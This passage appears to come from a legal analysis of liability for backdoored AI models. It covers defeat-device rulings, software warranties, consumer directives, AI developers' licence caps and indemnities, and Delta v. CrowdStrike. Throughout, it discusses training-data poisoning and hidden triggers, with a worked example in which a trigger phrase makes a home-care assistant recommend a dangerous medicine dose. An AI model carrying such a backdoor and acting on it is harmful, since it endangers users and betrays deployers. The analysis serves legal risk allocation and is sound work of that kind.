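Concealing a known defect can also extend these deadlines. In many US states, fraudulent concealment suspends the limitation period, and the UCC leaves those state rules in place. In England, deliberate concealment removes the 15-year limit, and the claimant has six years from when it discovered the concealment or reasonably could have. A developer that finds a backdoor and hides it may remain open to claims for much longer than one that never knew about it.

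### Volkswagen's defeat devices

The closest decided cases concern diesel cars. Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. On the road it switched back, and the car emitted more nitrogen oxides. This closely resembles a backdoor, although a backdoor's trigger may be much rarer than ordinary driving.

German buyers have only a short time to sue the seller (normally two years from delivery), so most sued the manufacturer in tort, according to Betriebs-Berater's *„Abgasskandal“-Entscheidungen des BGH* (2020). The leading judgment is *Urteil VI ZR 252/19* (2020) of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The claimant had paid €31,490 for a used Volkswagen in January 2014. The court ordered Volkswagen to take the car back and pay him €25,616.10, the price less €5,873.90 for the 52,229 kilometres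 he had driven.

The court relied on section 826 of the German Civil Code, which covers intentional harm that offends common decency. It found that Volkswagen had made a strategic decision to deceive the approval authority and had exploited the trust of buyers who could not check the software. The court treated this as equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly. The harm was the unwanted purchase itself, so the buyer could win even if the car was objectively worth what he had paid. A deployer that found a backdoor the developer had deliberately planted could make a similar argument before the trigger had fired.

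The buyer could not know who at Volkswagen had approved the software. The court held that he had produced enough evidence to require the company to explain, partly because the decision affected a whole series of engines worldwide and carried serious risks for the group. Volkswagen had to describe its internal investigations and their findings. It did not do this adequately, and the court therefore accepted that its former board had known about the software. A deployer could ask for the same treatment, but a single backdoor in a model is much weaker evidence that senior managers knew.

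Intent remained essential to claims under section 826. In *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines Diesel-Neufahrzeugs* (2021), the Bundesgerichtshof held that fitting temperature-dependent emissions controls is not immoral in itself. It also mattered whether the people responsible knew they were using an unlawful device.

In case C-100/21, against Mercedes-Benz, the EU Court of Justice helped buyers who couldn't prove intent. A German court had asked whether EU vehicle rules protect individual buyers, because if they do, German law can award compensation for ordinary negligence. The EU court answered that they do, according to its press release, *The purchaser of a vehicle equipped with an unlawful defeat device has…* (2023). Manufacturers must give each buyer a certificate stating that the car complies with EU law, which creates a direct link between manufacturer and buyer.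 Member states must therefore give the buyer a right to compensation where an unlawful device has caused damage.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025) that a manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing to official approval of the car. It also held that a buyer can claim for an unlawful device that arrived in a later software update. One of the two buyers was already too late to claim for the original device. The ruling suggests that a hosted model's latest update could matter more than its first version, although the court was interpreting vehicle rules. The court also accepted in principle the German practice of limiting this kind of compensation to between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, provided the amount is adequate.

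France's highest civil court reached a similar result through contract law. It held that a car with an unlawful defeat device does not conform to the contract, and that the breach is serious enough to end the sale (Droit des contrats, *Dieselgate*, 2025). Buyers have five years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the defect. A deployer that could show the backdoor broke a specific legal standard might prefer this claim to the two-year guarantee.

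The analogy with Volkswagen is much weaker when an outsider has poisoned the developer's training data. Volkswagen chose its software and benefited from it, but this developer has deceived nobody, so section 826 does not apply. The Mercedes-Benz ruling does not help the deployer either, because it depends on a ban on defeat devices and a certificate given to each buyer. A foundation model comes with no comparable certificate, so the deployer would have to find another law that protects its interests.

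### What changes with the person who planted it

If an outsider poisoned the training data, the backdoor was in the model when the developer delivered it. The developer would owe full damages under the French guarantee, and Louisiana law would treat it as a manufacturer that knew of the defect. A common-law claim for concealment would fail, even though the defect and the deployer's loss would be the same.

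The developer's knowledge is harder to judge when a rogue employee planted the backdoor. Under the French and Louisiana guarantees, the result is the same as when an outsider did it. Common-law courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but they may refuse when the employee was acting entirely against the employer's interests. In the Volkswagen judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof noted that a company can be liable for less senior staff unless it shows that it chose and supervised them properly. A developer that let one engineer change the training code without review might struggle to show that.

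A developer that planted the backdoor, or knew of it at delivery, is liable under the French and Louisiana guarantees if they apply to the licence. It is also the most exposed to claims for concealment. Section 826 is a realistic basis for a claim in Germany, and fraud may defeat a liability cap. If the developer learned of the backdoor only after delivery, a common-law court would look at what it had told the deployer and whether it later had a duty to correct those statements.

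If someone downstream added the backdoor, the developer can argue that its model was clean on delivery. The deployer can then claim against whoever altered the model, provided that person sold it and can be found. If the deployer introduced the backdoor through its own fine-tuning, it has no latent-defect claim against the developer. The deployer's customers may still have a claim against the deployer, and in France a professional seller could not use its ignorance of the defect as a defence.

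## Implied warranties and how licences disclaim them

A deployer that cannot prove what the developer knew needs a promise about quality that binds the developer even if it did not know about the backdoor. An implied warranty is such a promise, and the law adds it to a contract unless the parties validly exclude it. In the United States, the main implied warranties come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code. But Article 2 covers only goods, and most software licences disclaim its warranties.

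### Is a licensed model goods?

Elvy (2023) explains in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection* that Article 2 defines goods as movable things and deals mainly with sales, in which the seller passes title to the buyer for a price. A model isn't obviously movable, and developers seldom sell one outright. US courts have still treated most standard software as goods. FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts* cites two federal appeal decisions to that effect, RRX Industries v. Lab-Con (1985) and Advent Systems v. Unisys (1991). In Rottner v. AVG (2013), AVG argued that its computer tune-up program fell outside Article 2. According to *Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp's EULA Fails* (2013), the court disagreed because AVG had not built the program to the customer's specifications and so was not selling a service.

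Weights that a deployer downloads and runs on its own hardware fit fairly well with decisions that treat software as goods. The weak point is that a licence normally leaves title with the developer. A federal appeal court still applied the UCC to a software licence in ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), but a court in Washington state wrote in 2010 that most authority favoured ordinary contract law for licences. A model trained to order is also less likely to count as goods, because some courts treat custom software as a service.

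Hosted access is harder to fit into Article 2. In *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, Marquette had applied for a federal grant through Kuali's online software. A bug counted some entries twice, which pushed the budget over the $3,750,000 maximum, and Marquette lost the grant. It sued for nearly $4.5 million. The contract limited its warranty remedy to ending the contract and getting back prepaid fees, so Marquette argued that the UCC applied and entitled it to more.

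The court accepted that the underlying software was a good, but held that the UCC did not apply because Marquette was mainly buying services. Marquette could have downloaded a version of the software for free. The court reasoned that it was paying more than $37,000 a year because it lacked the staff and equipment to run the software itself. The university's negligence claim also failed, because the contract excluded liability for lost revenue and consequential losses in tort as well as in contract.

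A company that pays a cloud provider to run an open-weight model is in almost the same position as Marquette. A customer of a closed model has a better argument, since it can't get the model for free and is paying partly for the model itself. But the court also gave weight to the fact that Kuali transferred nothing permanently, and that is equally true of hosted models.

Under amendments to the UCC approved in 2022, which each state must enact, Article 2's rules on goods apply to the goods in a contract that combines goods and services, even if the services predominate. This could help a customer who buys the home-care assistant inside a smart speaker. Elvy warns, however, that the warranty might cover the speaker but not the online software it depends on, and that a company can put the software in a separate agreement.

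Outside Article 2, ordinary contract law applies, and it implies fewer promises about quality. Virginia and Maryland are exceptions because they adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model statute on software licences that includes its own merchantability warranty. Courts elsewhere sometimes apply Article 2 by analogy, but a deployer can't count on that.

### A model that works except on its trigger

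Under section 2-314, a merchant promises that its goods are merchantable, which mainly means fit for their ordinary purposes. The buyer must have notified the seller, and must show that the goods were unmerchantable when sold and that this caused its loss. A dormant backdoor in delivered weights meets the timing requirement because the defect is already present at delivery. The developer would probably reply that merchantable goods need not be perfect and that a model which handles millions of requests correctly is as good as any other software. Hillman (2010), in *Contract Law in Context*, accepts that the meaning of "merchantable" is controversial for software because most software has glitches.

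In re Carrier IQ (2015) gives the deployer a reasonable argument that a model with a hidden backdoor is unmerchantable. Mobile phone buyers alleged that concealed software was intercepting their communications. A federal court in California refused to dismiss their merchantability claim because people reasonably expect to communicate by phone without a third party secretly listening. Buyers of a model presumably also expect it not to follow an attacker's concealed instructions. However, the ruling only let the claim proceed, and the alleged interception was ongoing, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

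The type of trigger could matter too. In the worked example, the trigger was an ordinary phrase, so the assistant was unsafe in ordinary use. If the trigger never arose in normal work, the developer could more easily blame the loss on a later attack. That defence seems weaker for an agent sold to browse the web, which will routinely encounter hostile text.

Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of companies through a website usually knows neither. But if its sales staff recommended the model for medicine reminders, the warranty could arise, and the dangerous dose would be strong evidence of a breach.

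### What a disclaimer removes

Section 2-316 makes both warranties easy to exclude. A written disclaimer of merchantability must be conspicuous and mention merchantability by name. A disclaimer of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous, but needs no particular words. In Communications Group v. Warner Communications (1988), a New York court rejected a disclaimer because it used the wrong words and was too hard to notice. But a competent lawyer can avoid these mistakes, and Musser (2025) reports in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that courts routinely enforce software disclaimers, even in standard forms that the customer had no chance to negotiate.

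The words "as is" normally exclude all implied warranties. The buyer then bears the risk of both visible and latent defects, including those that neither side could have found. A buyer who expects ordinary bugs can ask for a lower price, but it is hard to see how a deployer would price a backdoor that nobody knows about.

A buyer can also lose an implied warranty without any disclaimer. If the buyer examined the goods before entering the contract, or refused the seller's request to examine them, the warranty doesn't cover defects that the examination ought to have revealed. A developer that asks a licensee to scan the weights first could rely on this rule for a fixed-phrase backdoor. The rule would be less useful against a deployer with only hosted access, who cannot scan the weights.

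Specific factual promises are harder to disclaim than implied warranties. In Consolidated Data Terminals v. Applied Digital Data Systems (1983), a general disclaimer did not override a specification that computer terminals would run at 19,200 baud, according to FindLaw. LexBlog reports that the court in Rottner dismissed the merchantability claim but treated AVG's marketing statements about what the program did as an express warranty. A statement in the documentation that a model contains no hidden triggers might be treated the same way, though few developers are likely to make such a statement.

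In the 1990s, the drafters of a proposed UCC article on software considered an implied warranty that software was free of viruses. Their May 1997 draft required only reasonable care to keep out undisclosed viruses. Except in some mass-market sales, a supplier could disclaim even that duty by stating that it had done nothing to exclude viruses.

Many publishers of open weights use the MIT or Apache 2.0 software licence. Both provide the work "as is" and disclaim all warranties, including those of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. The MIT licence also excludes all liability, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. Apache 2.0 excludes liability for damages unless applicable law requires it, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. It also makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable. Under Apache 2.0, someone who redistributes the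 weights may charge for a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A deployer that wants protection could therefore buy it from a company that packages and supports the model, if one is willing to take the risk.

### The warranty that a seller could not disclaim

The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private organisation of judges, lawyers and academics whose publications often influence US courts. On 19 May 2009 its members approved the Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. Under section 3.05(b), quoted in *New rules for software contracts* (Corbet, 2009), anyone who supplies software for money warrants to every party in the normal chain of distribution that the software has "no material hidden defects" that the supplier knew about when handing it over. The parties cannot exclude this warranty.

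A defect is material if the customer does not get substantially what it bargained for. It is hidden if no test that the customer ran, or should have run, would have exposed it. The supplier must actually have known of the defect; carelessly failing to find it is not enough. A backdoor that can make the model recommend a dangerous dose of medicine would probably count as material, and most deployers would have no test that exposed it.

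The Principles cover licences and hosted access as well as sales, so a deployer would not have to prove that a model is goods. They exclude digital databases, however, and a developer might argue that a model's weights are data because they are tables of numbers. That argument seems weak, since the weights perform the function the customer is paying for.

Hillman and O'Rourke (2009) argued in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* that the section restates existing law, namely the duty to disclose in contract law and the tort of fraudulent concealment. If only the supplier knows of a defect, the supplier is best able to avoid the loss. Hillman adds that disclosure saves customers from paying to search for something the supplier has already found.

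Hillman and O'Rourke justify the ban on disclaimers by arguing that a customer who is told that the supplier gives no assurances will not take this to mean that the supplier knows the software is largely worthless. They argue that an "as is" clause should cover only defects the supplier does not know about. A supplier that wants protection from the warranty can disclose the defect.

Software companies objected strongly. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually opponents, denied in a joint letter to the ALI that there was any "great failure" of quality to justify mandatory rules, according to CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*. Companies also complained that "material" and "hidden" were vague, and they predicted more lawsuits and a flood of notices to customers. In CBS News's *Mandatory Software Warranties for Everyone*, Mark Radcliffe, a lawyer who had represented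 software vendors, said a supplier would become liable to customers with whom it had no contract. The Linux Foundation (2009) said the Principles interfered with open-source licences. But the warranty applies only to software supplied for money, so it would not cover weights that anyone can download for free. A company that charged to host the same weights would give the warranty, but only for defects that the company itself knew about.

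It can be hard to tell when a supplier knows of a defect. The software-testing expert Cem Kaner supported the warranty in *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, but asked whether a bug is "known" if nobody can reproduce it or if only one customer has reported it. For a backdoor, the equivalent might be a positive scan or an email from a stranger. The Principles' reporters would give a supplier reasonable time to investigate. Because detectors sometimes flag clean models, one positive scan probably would not amount to knowledge, but a developer that had reproduced the harmful behaviour would clearly know.

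Disclosure is also risky, because publishing the trigger would show other attackers how to use it. The official comment requires only enough disclosure for a reasonable customer to understand that the defect exists and its basic nature, so a developer could presumably keep the exact trigger phrase secret. Under the comment, a notice on the supplier's website is generally not enough, although Hillman later wrote that it sometimes should be.

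A reader of Kaner's article predicted that suppliers would test less so that they could deny knowing about defects. Kaner replied that customers would soon report the bugs, leaving the supplier with the same duty to disclose and a worse reputation. That reply is persuasive for ordinary bugs, but customers won't report a backdoor that has never been triggered, so a developer that avoids looking for one could remain ignorant of it for years. Hillman's argument that engineers will inevitably discover defects as they build the software fails for the same reason.

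The Principles are not law unless a court adopts them. Eric Goldman, a law professor and ALI member, told CIO that judges might ignore them because the ALI had published them as "principles" rather than a "restatement" of existing law. Judgments that rest on section 3.05(b) are hard to find. Elvy mentioned it in 2023 as one of several sources that allow for software warranties, but cited no case applying it.

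Even if a court adopted the section, it would rarely help the deployer. If an outsider poisoned the training data, the developer did not know of the backdoor and is not liable. The same is true if someone downstream added the backdoor, although a paid supplier that knowingly passed on the altered model would breach its own warranty. If a rogue employee planted it, the deployer would have to persuade the court to treat that employee's knowledge as the developer's. A developer is clearly liable only if it planted the backdoor or knew of it before the transfer, not if it discovers it a month after delivering the weights. With hosted access, a deployer could argue that each renewal or new version is a fresh transfer, which would make a developer liable if it learned of the backdoor and kept selling.

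### Consumer rules that nobody can waive

Directive (EU) 2019/770, the Digital Content Directive, gives European consumers a warranty that doesn't depend on the supplier's knowledge. It applies when a business supplies digital content or a digital service to a consumer for a price or, in most cases, for personal data. The product must be fit for the purposes that products of its type are normally used for, and as secure as consumers can reasonably expect. A home-care assistant with a backdoor fails both requirements, and the deployer is in breach even if it had no way of finding the backdoor.

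An "as is" clause doesn't help the deployer, because the deployer can depart from these standards only if it tells the consumer specifically which feature falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. The deployer can hardly do that for a backdoor it doesn't know about. If the defect appears while the deployer is supplying an ongoing service, the deployer must also prove that the service conformed.

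The consumer can require the deployer to fix the product. If that fails or the defect is serious, she can claim a price reduction or end the contract. National law governs damages. German law, for example, lets a supplier avoid them by proving it was not at fault, so an injured user might get her subscription fee back but no compensation under the contract for her injury.

The Digital Content Directive also gives a business that is liable to consumers a right of redress against whoever earlier in the supply chain caused the problem. But national law decides whom the business can pursue and on what conditions, so a deployer can't be sure of recovering its loss from a developer whose licence disclaims everything. The directive does not apply to open-source software if the supplier takes no payment and uses personal data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.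 A deployer that builds a paid product on open weights must therefore meet the directive's full standard, even though the publisher of the weights owes the deployer's customers nothing under it.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety, and fit for any purpose the consumer has made known. The trader can't exclude these terms. The consumer can claim damages for breach without proving carelessness, which makes the Act more useful than the EU rules to someone with a serious injury. A separate rule covers damage to the consumer's device or other digital content, such as the deleted files, but only if reasonable care would have prevented it. If a court classed the assistant as a service, the deployer would owe only reasonable care and skill, and a hidden backdoor might not breach that duty.

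US consumers have less protection. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act stops a business that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming implied warranties. But the Act covers only tangible products. According to FindLaw, it also doesn't cover a component supplier's warranty to a manufacturer, which is the closest equivalent to the developer's licence.

### What each party could recover

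The table assumes that the developer did not know of the backdoor and that both companies validly disclaimed the implied warranties wherever the law allowed it. It covers only the warranty and conformity rules in this section.

| Party and loss | From the deployer | From the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Injured user, €300,000 | EU: a remedy for the faulty service, and damages if national law allows. UK: damages if the assistant is digital content. US: probably nothing | Nothing |
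| Users who lost files, €50,000 | The same, plus the UK rule on damaged digital content if the deployer was careless | Nothing |
| Care agency, €400,000 | Nothing, because it is not a consumer | Nothing |
| Deployer, €2,000,000 | Not applicable | US: nothing. EU: redress for consumer claims if national law allows, but not for the recall itself |

If the developer had not disclaimed merchantability and a US court treated the weights as goods, the deployer could in principle recover the €2,000,000 and whatever it had to pay its customers, up to the full €2,750,000. The care agency would still struggle to sue the developer directly, because Elvy notes that a buyer generally can't recover economic loss under an implied warranty from a manufacturer it didn't buy from.

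Under Kuali's terms for hosted access, the deployer could end the contract and recover its prepaid fees for the remaining months. If it had paid €150,000 for the year and four months remained, it would get back €50,000, less than 2% of the total loss.

If the developer had known of the backdoor before the transfer and a court adopted section 3.05(b), all four rows could change. The warranty extends to everyone in the normal chain of distribution, so the users and the care agency could try to claim from the developer as well.

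## What licence contracts promise and exclude

Once a developer has disclaimed the implied warranties, a deployer can rely only on the promises the developer chose to make. Most deployers accept the developer's standard business terms, though a large customer can sometimes negotiate better ones. None of the five suppliers compared below promises that its model is free of hidden backdoors, and none agrees to pay for the harm if it has one.

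### Five sets of standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement both cover hosted access. OpenAI has since reissued its agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to online terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026 and lists the same 12-month cap, intellectual-property indemnity and exclusion of consequential losses. The other three rows follow Google Cloud's general terms, the Microsoft Customer Agreement and Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama 4 models, all as they stood in 2025.

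An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses or claims. In four of these contracts each side indemnifies the other, but under Meta's licence only the customer indemnifies Meta.

| Developer | What it warrants | Claims it covers for the customer | Losses it excludes | Cap on its liability | Claims the customer covers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only that it may enter into the contract | Intellectual-property claims over the service, training data or outputs | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits and data | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Claims related to inputs, or to use that breaks the usage rules |
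| OpenAI | The service will materially match its documentation | Intellectual-property claims | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event; no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to use in breach of the agreement |
| Google | Authority to contract and compliance with the law | Intellectual-property claims, including over training data and outputs | Indirect losses, lost revenue and profits | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event; no cap for fraud | Claims over the customer's materials, or use that breaks the usage rules |
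| Microsoft | The service will meet its service-level agreement | Intellectual-property claims, including over outputs of covered products | Indirect losses, lost profits, business interruption | For subscriptions, fees paid in the 12 months before the incident | Claims over the customer's data, or that its use broke the law or harmed someone |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Nothing | None | Indirect losses and lost profits | No figure | Any claim related to the customer's use or distribution of the model |

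The lack of a liability cap in Meta's licence does little to help a deployer. Meta supplies the weights free of charge and "as is", so the deployer would struggle to find a promise that Meta had broken.

OpenAI's warranty is the most useful of the five. If OpenAI's documentation describes a model that follows the deployer's instructions, a deployer could argue that a model obeying an attacker's trigger doesn't match the documentation. OpenAI would probably answer, as a developer would to a merchantability claim, that a model can match its documentation "in all material respects" without being perfect. Such a warranty seems fairly unusual. According to an unsigned reference site, stateofai.pages.dev, the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that only 17% of AI contracts include such a warranty, while 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability.

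Anthropic and Google both promise to comply with the laws that apply to providing their services. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and protect them against cyberattack. If a developer neglected those duties and an attacker poisoned its model as a result, a deployer could argue that the developer also broke its contract. The claim would still be subject to the contract's exclusions and liability cap.

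### Indemnities for copyright, not for sabotage

Developers wrote their indemnities in response to copyright lawsuits. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic, near the end of 2023, joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and others in offering customers protection over what their models generate. Anthropic's indemnity still covers only third-party claims that a customer's authorised, paid use of the service violates an intellectual-property right. A user who took a dangerous dose of medicine would not be making that kind of claim, so Anthropic would not have to defend or reimburse the deployer.

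A deployer might have an uncapped indemnity against a publisher's claim if an attacker's trigger made the model reproduce a copyrighted novel, but it would have none if the same trigger made the model injure someone. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude beta services from every indemnity, so a deployer that builds on a trial version would lack even the copyright indemnity.

The customer's indemnity can make the deployer pay even when the victim sues the developer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it require the customer to reimburse it for third-party claims related to the customer's application, with no exception for claims that OpenAI's own model caused. The cap does not limit this obligation. In the worked example, the injured user, the people who lost their files and the care agency together lose €750,000. If they all sued a developer with these terms and won in full, the developer could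 ask the deployer for that amount, on top of the €2,000,000 the deployer had already spent on the recall.

The deployer could reasonably object, because California courts generally want explicit wording before they make one party pay for the other's active negligence, and this clause has none. A court might therefore refuse to make the deployer reimburse the developer if the developer had been careless. The objection would not help the deployer if an outsider had poisoned the data despite the developer's careful screening.

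Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. Customers do not have to cover every claim about their applications, but they do have to cover claims "related to" their own or their users' inputs. In the worked example, the trigger is an ordinary phrase in a user's message, which is an input. Anthropic's exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of the agreement do not mention negligence. Anthropic could therefore argue that the deployer must pay, though this would be a harsh reading and an arbitrator might well reject it. Legislators have proposed bills that would void some indemnities of this kind.

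### What the deployer can recover under the cap

If the cap equals 12 months' fees, the deployer in the worked example recovers at most €150,000 of the €2,000,000 it spent on recall and clean-up, or 7.5%. If it has also paid €750,000 to its customers, the €150,000 has to cover both losses, and the share falls to about 5.5%. The cap does not bind the injured user, and the revised EU Product Liability Directive does not let a developer limit by contract what it owes her.

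To recover even 7.5%, the deployer would have to show that the developer broke a promise or committed a tort, and that the recall was a direct loss. The deployer would argue that withdrawing a dangerous product is the natural result of receiving a dangerous model. The developer would call the cost consequential, and if the arbitrator agreed, the deployer would recover nothing. Anthropic's excluded losses include lost data and the cost of buying a substitute, so the cost of moving to another model would be especially hard to claim.

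It can also be unclear which 12 months of fees set the cap. OpenAI counts the fees paid before "the event giving rise to liability". That event is usually obvious with an ordinary bug, but with a backdoor it might be the day the trigger fired or the day the developer first supplied the poisoned model. If the deployer had been paying €12,500 a month for only eight months when the trigger fired, the cap would be €100,000, or 5% of the recall cost, counting back from that day, but zero counting back from the first day of service. An arbitrator would probably avoid the second reading, but a deployer negotiating its own contract could remove the doubt by setting a minimum cap.

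### Would a "no malicious code" warranty cover a model's weights?

Negotiated software contracts often contain a warranty against malicious code, but none of the five sets of terms does. In a typical version, the vendor promises that the software contains no viruses, worms, Trojan horses, time bombs, back doors or other code designed to damage or disable the customer's systems. Even if a deployer persuades a developer to add this warranty, it may not cover hidden backdoors.

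The first difficulty is the word "code", since the backdoor is in the model's weights. The deployer could reply that the weights serve the same function as code. That seems the better argument, but a court reading the list as a whole might conclude that the parties meant only conventional malware.

The term "back door" doesn't settle the matter either, because in software contracts it usually means a concealed way into a computer system. The backdoor in the home-care assistant makes it recommend a dangerous dose but gives nobody access. The phrase "designed to" is also a problem. If an outsider poisoned the developer's data, the developer can say that it designed nothing harmful. The attacker did design something harmful, but the deployer may be unable to prove what an unknown attacker intended.

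Wording that described the behaviour would avoid most of these disputes:

> The Developer warrants that, at first delivery and after each update, the Model contains no Hidden Behaviour. Hidden Behaviour means behaviour that a particular input or condition activates, that the Documentation does not disclose, and that causes the Model to act against the Customer's instructions or to harm people, data or systems. It includes behaviour in learned weights, whoever introduced it and whether or not the Developer knew of it. It excludes behaviour that the Customer's own training introduced.

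A developer would object that this also covers ordinary jailbreaks and accidental shortcuts, since a particular input activates those too. It would want to add a requirement that somebody planted the behaviour deliberately. The deployer should resist that addition, or at least ask for a presumption in the deployer's favour, because proving sabotage by a stranger could be impossible. One compromise is to exclude inputs that a user wrote to get around the model's restrictions. The ordinary phrase in the worked example would still count.

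The warranty also needs other clauses to support it. A deployer with hosted access has no copy of the model, so the contract should require the developer to keep each version and run a suspected trigger on it when asked. A breach of warranty doesn't lift the cap by itself. Without a separate, higher limit for hidden behaviour, the deployer in the example would receive only €150,000 even if it proved its case. An indemnity for injured users' claims would need its own clause.

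### Knowledge-based and absolute warranties

The draft warranty above is absolute, meaning the developer is liable even if it did not know of the backdoor. Developers are more likely to offer a warranty that they know of no hidden backdoor. That warranty, like the one the American Law Institute proposed, would leave the deployer with the loss if an outsider had poisoned the data without the developer's knowledge, which is the case that most needs a contract term. Under an absolute warranty, the developer would bear that loss, up to the cap.

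The knowledge-based version is again hard to apply to a rogue employee. Contracts for the sale of companies deal with a similar problem by naming the people whose knowledge counts and requiring them to make enquiries first. English law sometimes supplies the second requirement. In William Sindall v Cambridgeshire County Council (1994), the Court of Appeal held that a land seller's statement that it was not aware of a defect implied that it had made reasonable investigations. A deployer would do better to write the investigations into the contract than to rely on a court to infer them.

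Developers have a serious reason to refuse the absolute version, because the same model serves every deployer and one backdoor could harm many of them. Suppose the chance of a backdoor firing in a given year is 1 in 1,000 and the loss is the €2,750,000 of the worked example. The expected cost per deployer is €2,750 a year, and a developer could add that to its price because it is less than 2% of the €150,000 annual fee. But if 1,000 deployers suffered that loss from one backdoor, the developer would owe €2.75 billion against €150 million in yearly fees. An uncapped promise could bankrupt the developer, and then the deployers would not collect.

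That argument supports a limit, though not necessarily one of 12 months' fees. A cap of five times the annual fee would let the deployer recover up to €750,000, enough to cover its customers' losses but not its own recall. The developer could also warrant that it screened its training data, restricted who could change the training code, ran specified scans and disclosed the results. The deployer could then win by showing that the developer had skipped a step, without proving what anyone knew. The deployer would still lose if the developer had done everything it promised and missed the backdoor.

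### When a court will set a cap aside

Courts in all of the legal systems considered here enforce some liability caps between businesses and refuse to enforce others. The contract determines which system's law applies. Under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law governs the rest. An arbitrator in Dublin or San Francisco decides any dispute. A German or English deployer that accepted these terms could not assume its own country's protections would apply. Arbitration also tends to be private, so the first decision about a backdoored model may never become public.

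California's Civil Code § 1668 invalidates contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, for wilful injury to another's person or property, or for violating the law. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025), the California Supreme Court held that § 1668 also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. A sauce company had accused its manufacturer of copying its barbecue sauce and offering the copy to its main customer, the grocery chain Trader Joe's. Their contract ruled out damages for lost profits.

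The court added that parties may still limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the breach violates no independent legal duty. So a deployer that proves only a breach of warranty can recover no more than the cap. If the deployer proves that the developer hid a known backdoor, it can claim for fraud, and the cap should not limit that claim.

Irish law took a similar position on fraud in S Pearson & Son v Dublin Corporation (1907). A contractor received plans that misstated the position of an old wall. The contract required the contractor to check everything for itself, but the House of Lords held that this requirement would not protect the city if the statements were fraudulent. The case is useful to a deployer because developers' terms contain similar language. Anthropic's terms, for example, make customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose.

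New York courts won't let a contract protect a party from its own gross negligence, just as they won't for fraud. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), a fire spread through a Manhattan skyscraper after an alarm company's dispatcher ignored the signals. New York's highest court held that neither a clause excluding liability nor one limiting it to a nominal sum would protect the company if its conduct showed reckless indifference to the rights of others. In a 2020 case about mortgage securities, the same court held that this rule does not override every limit on contractual remedies. A developer would therefore argue that €150,000 is not a nominal sum and that the deployer agreed to it.

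In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a liability cap in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable. The court considers, among other things, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In St Albans v ICL (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers and cost a council about £1.3 million. The contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000, although ICL had insurance of £50 million, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. In Watford Electronics v Sanderson (2001), however, the Court of Appeal enforced a limit equal to the contract price, about £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million, because two experienced companies with similar bargaining power had negotiated it. A small deployer that clicked "I agree" looks more like the council. The reasonableness test doesn't apply, though, if English law governs the contract only because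 the parties chose it.

Germany's legal system is probably the best of these for a deployer. Section 276(3) of the Civil Code prevents a party from excluding liability for its own intentional acts in advance. German courts also generally refuse to enforce standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. Section 278 lets a company exclude liability for intentional acts by the people it uses to perform the contract, which leaves a gap in the protection against rogue employees. However, a company normally has to negotiate such an exclusion individually, so one in standard terms would probably fail.

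The cap is therefore weakest when the developer planted or concealed the backdoor, and strongest when an outsider poisoned the data even though the developer took sensible precautions. Missing a few hundred poisoned documents among billions is unlikely to be gross negligence in any jurisdiction, but letting any engineer change the training code without review, or ignoring a scan that had found a working trigger, might be. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so its customers would not need a court to set the cap aside, but they would still have to prove the negligence or misconduct.

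### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A dispute over a failed software update is testing how far a liability cap can protect a supplier after a very large loss. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

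Delta sued in Georgia, where a contractual limit on liability generally does not protect a party from its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court allowed the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The judge also allowed a narrower fraud claim, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's systems. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much Delta could recover.

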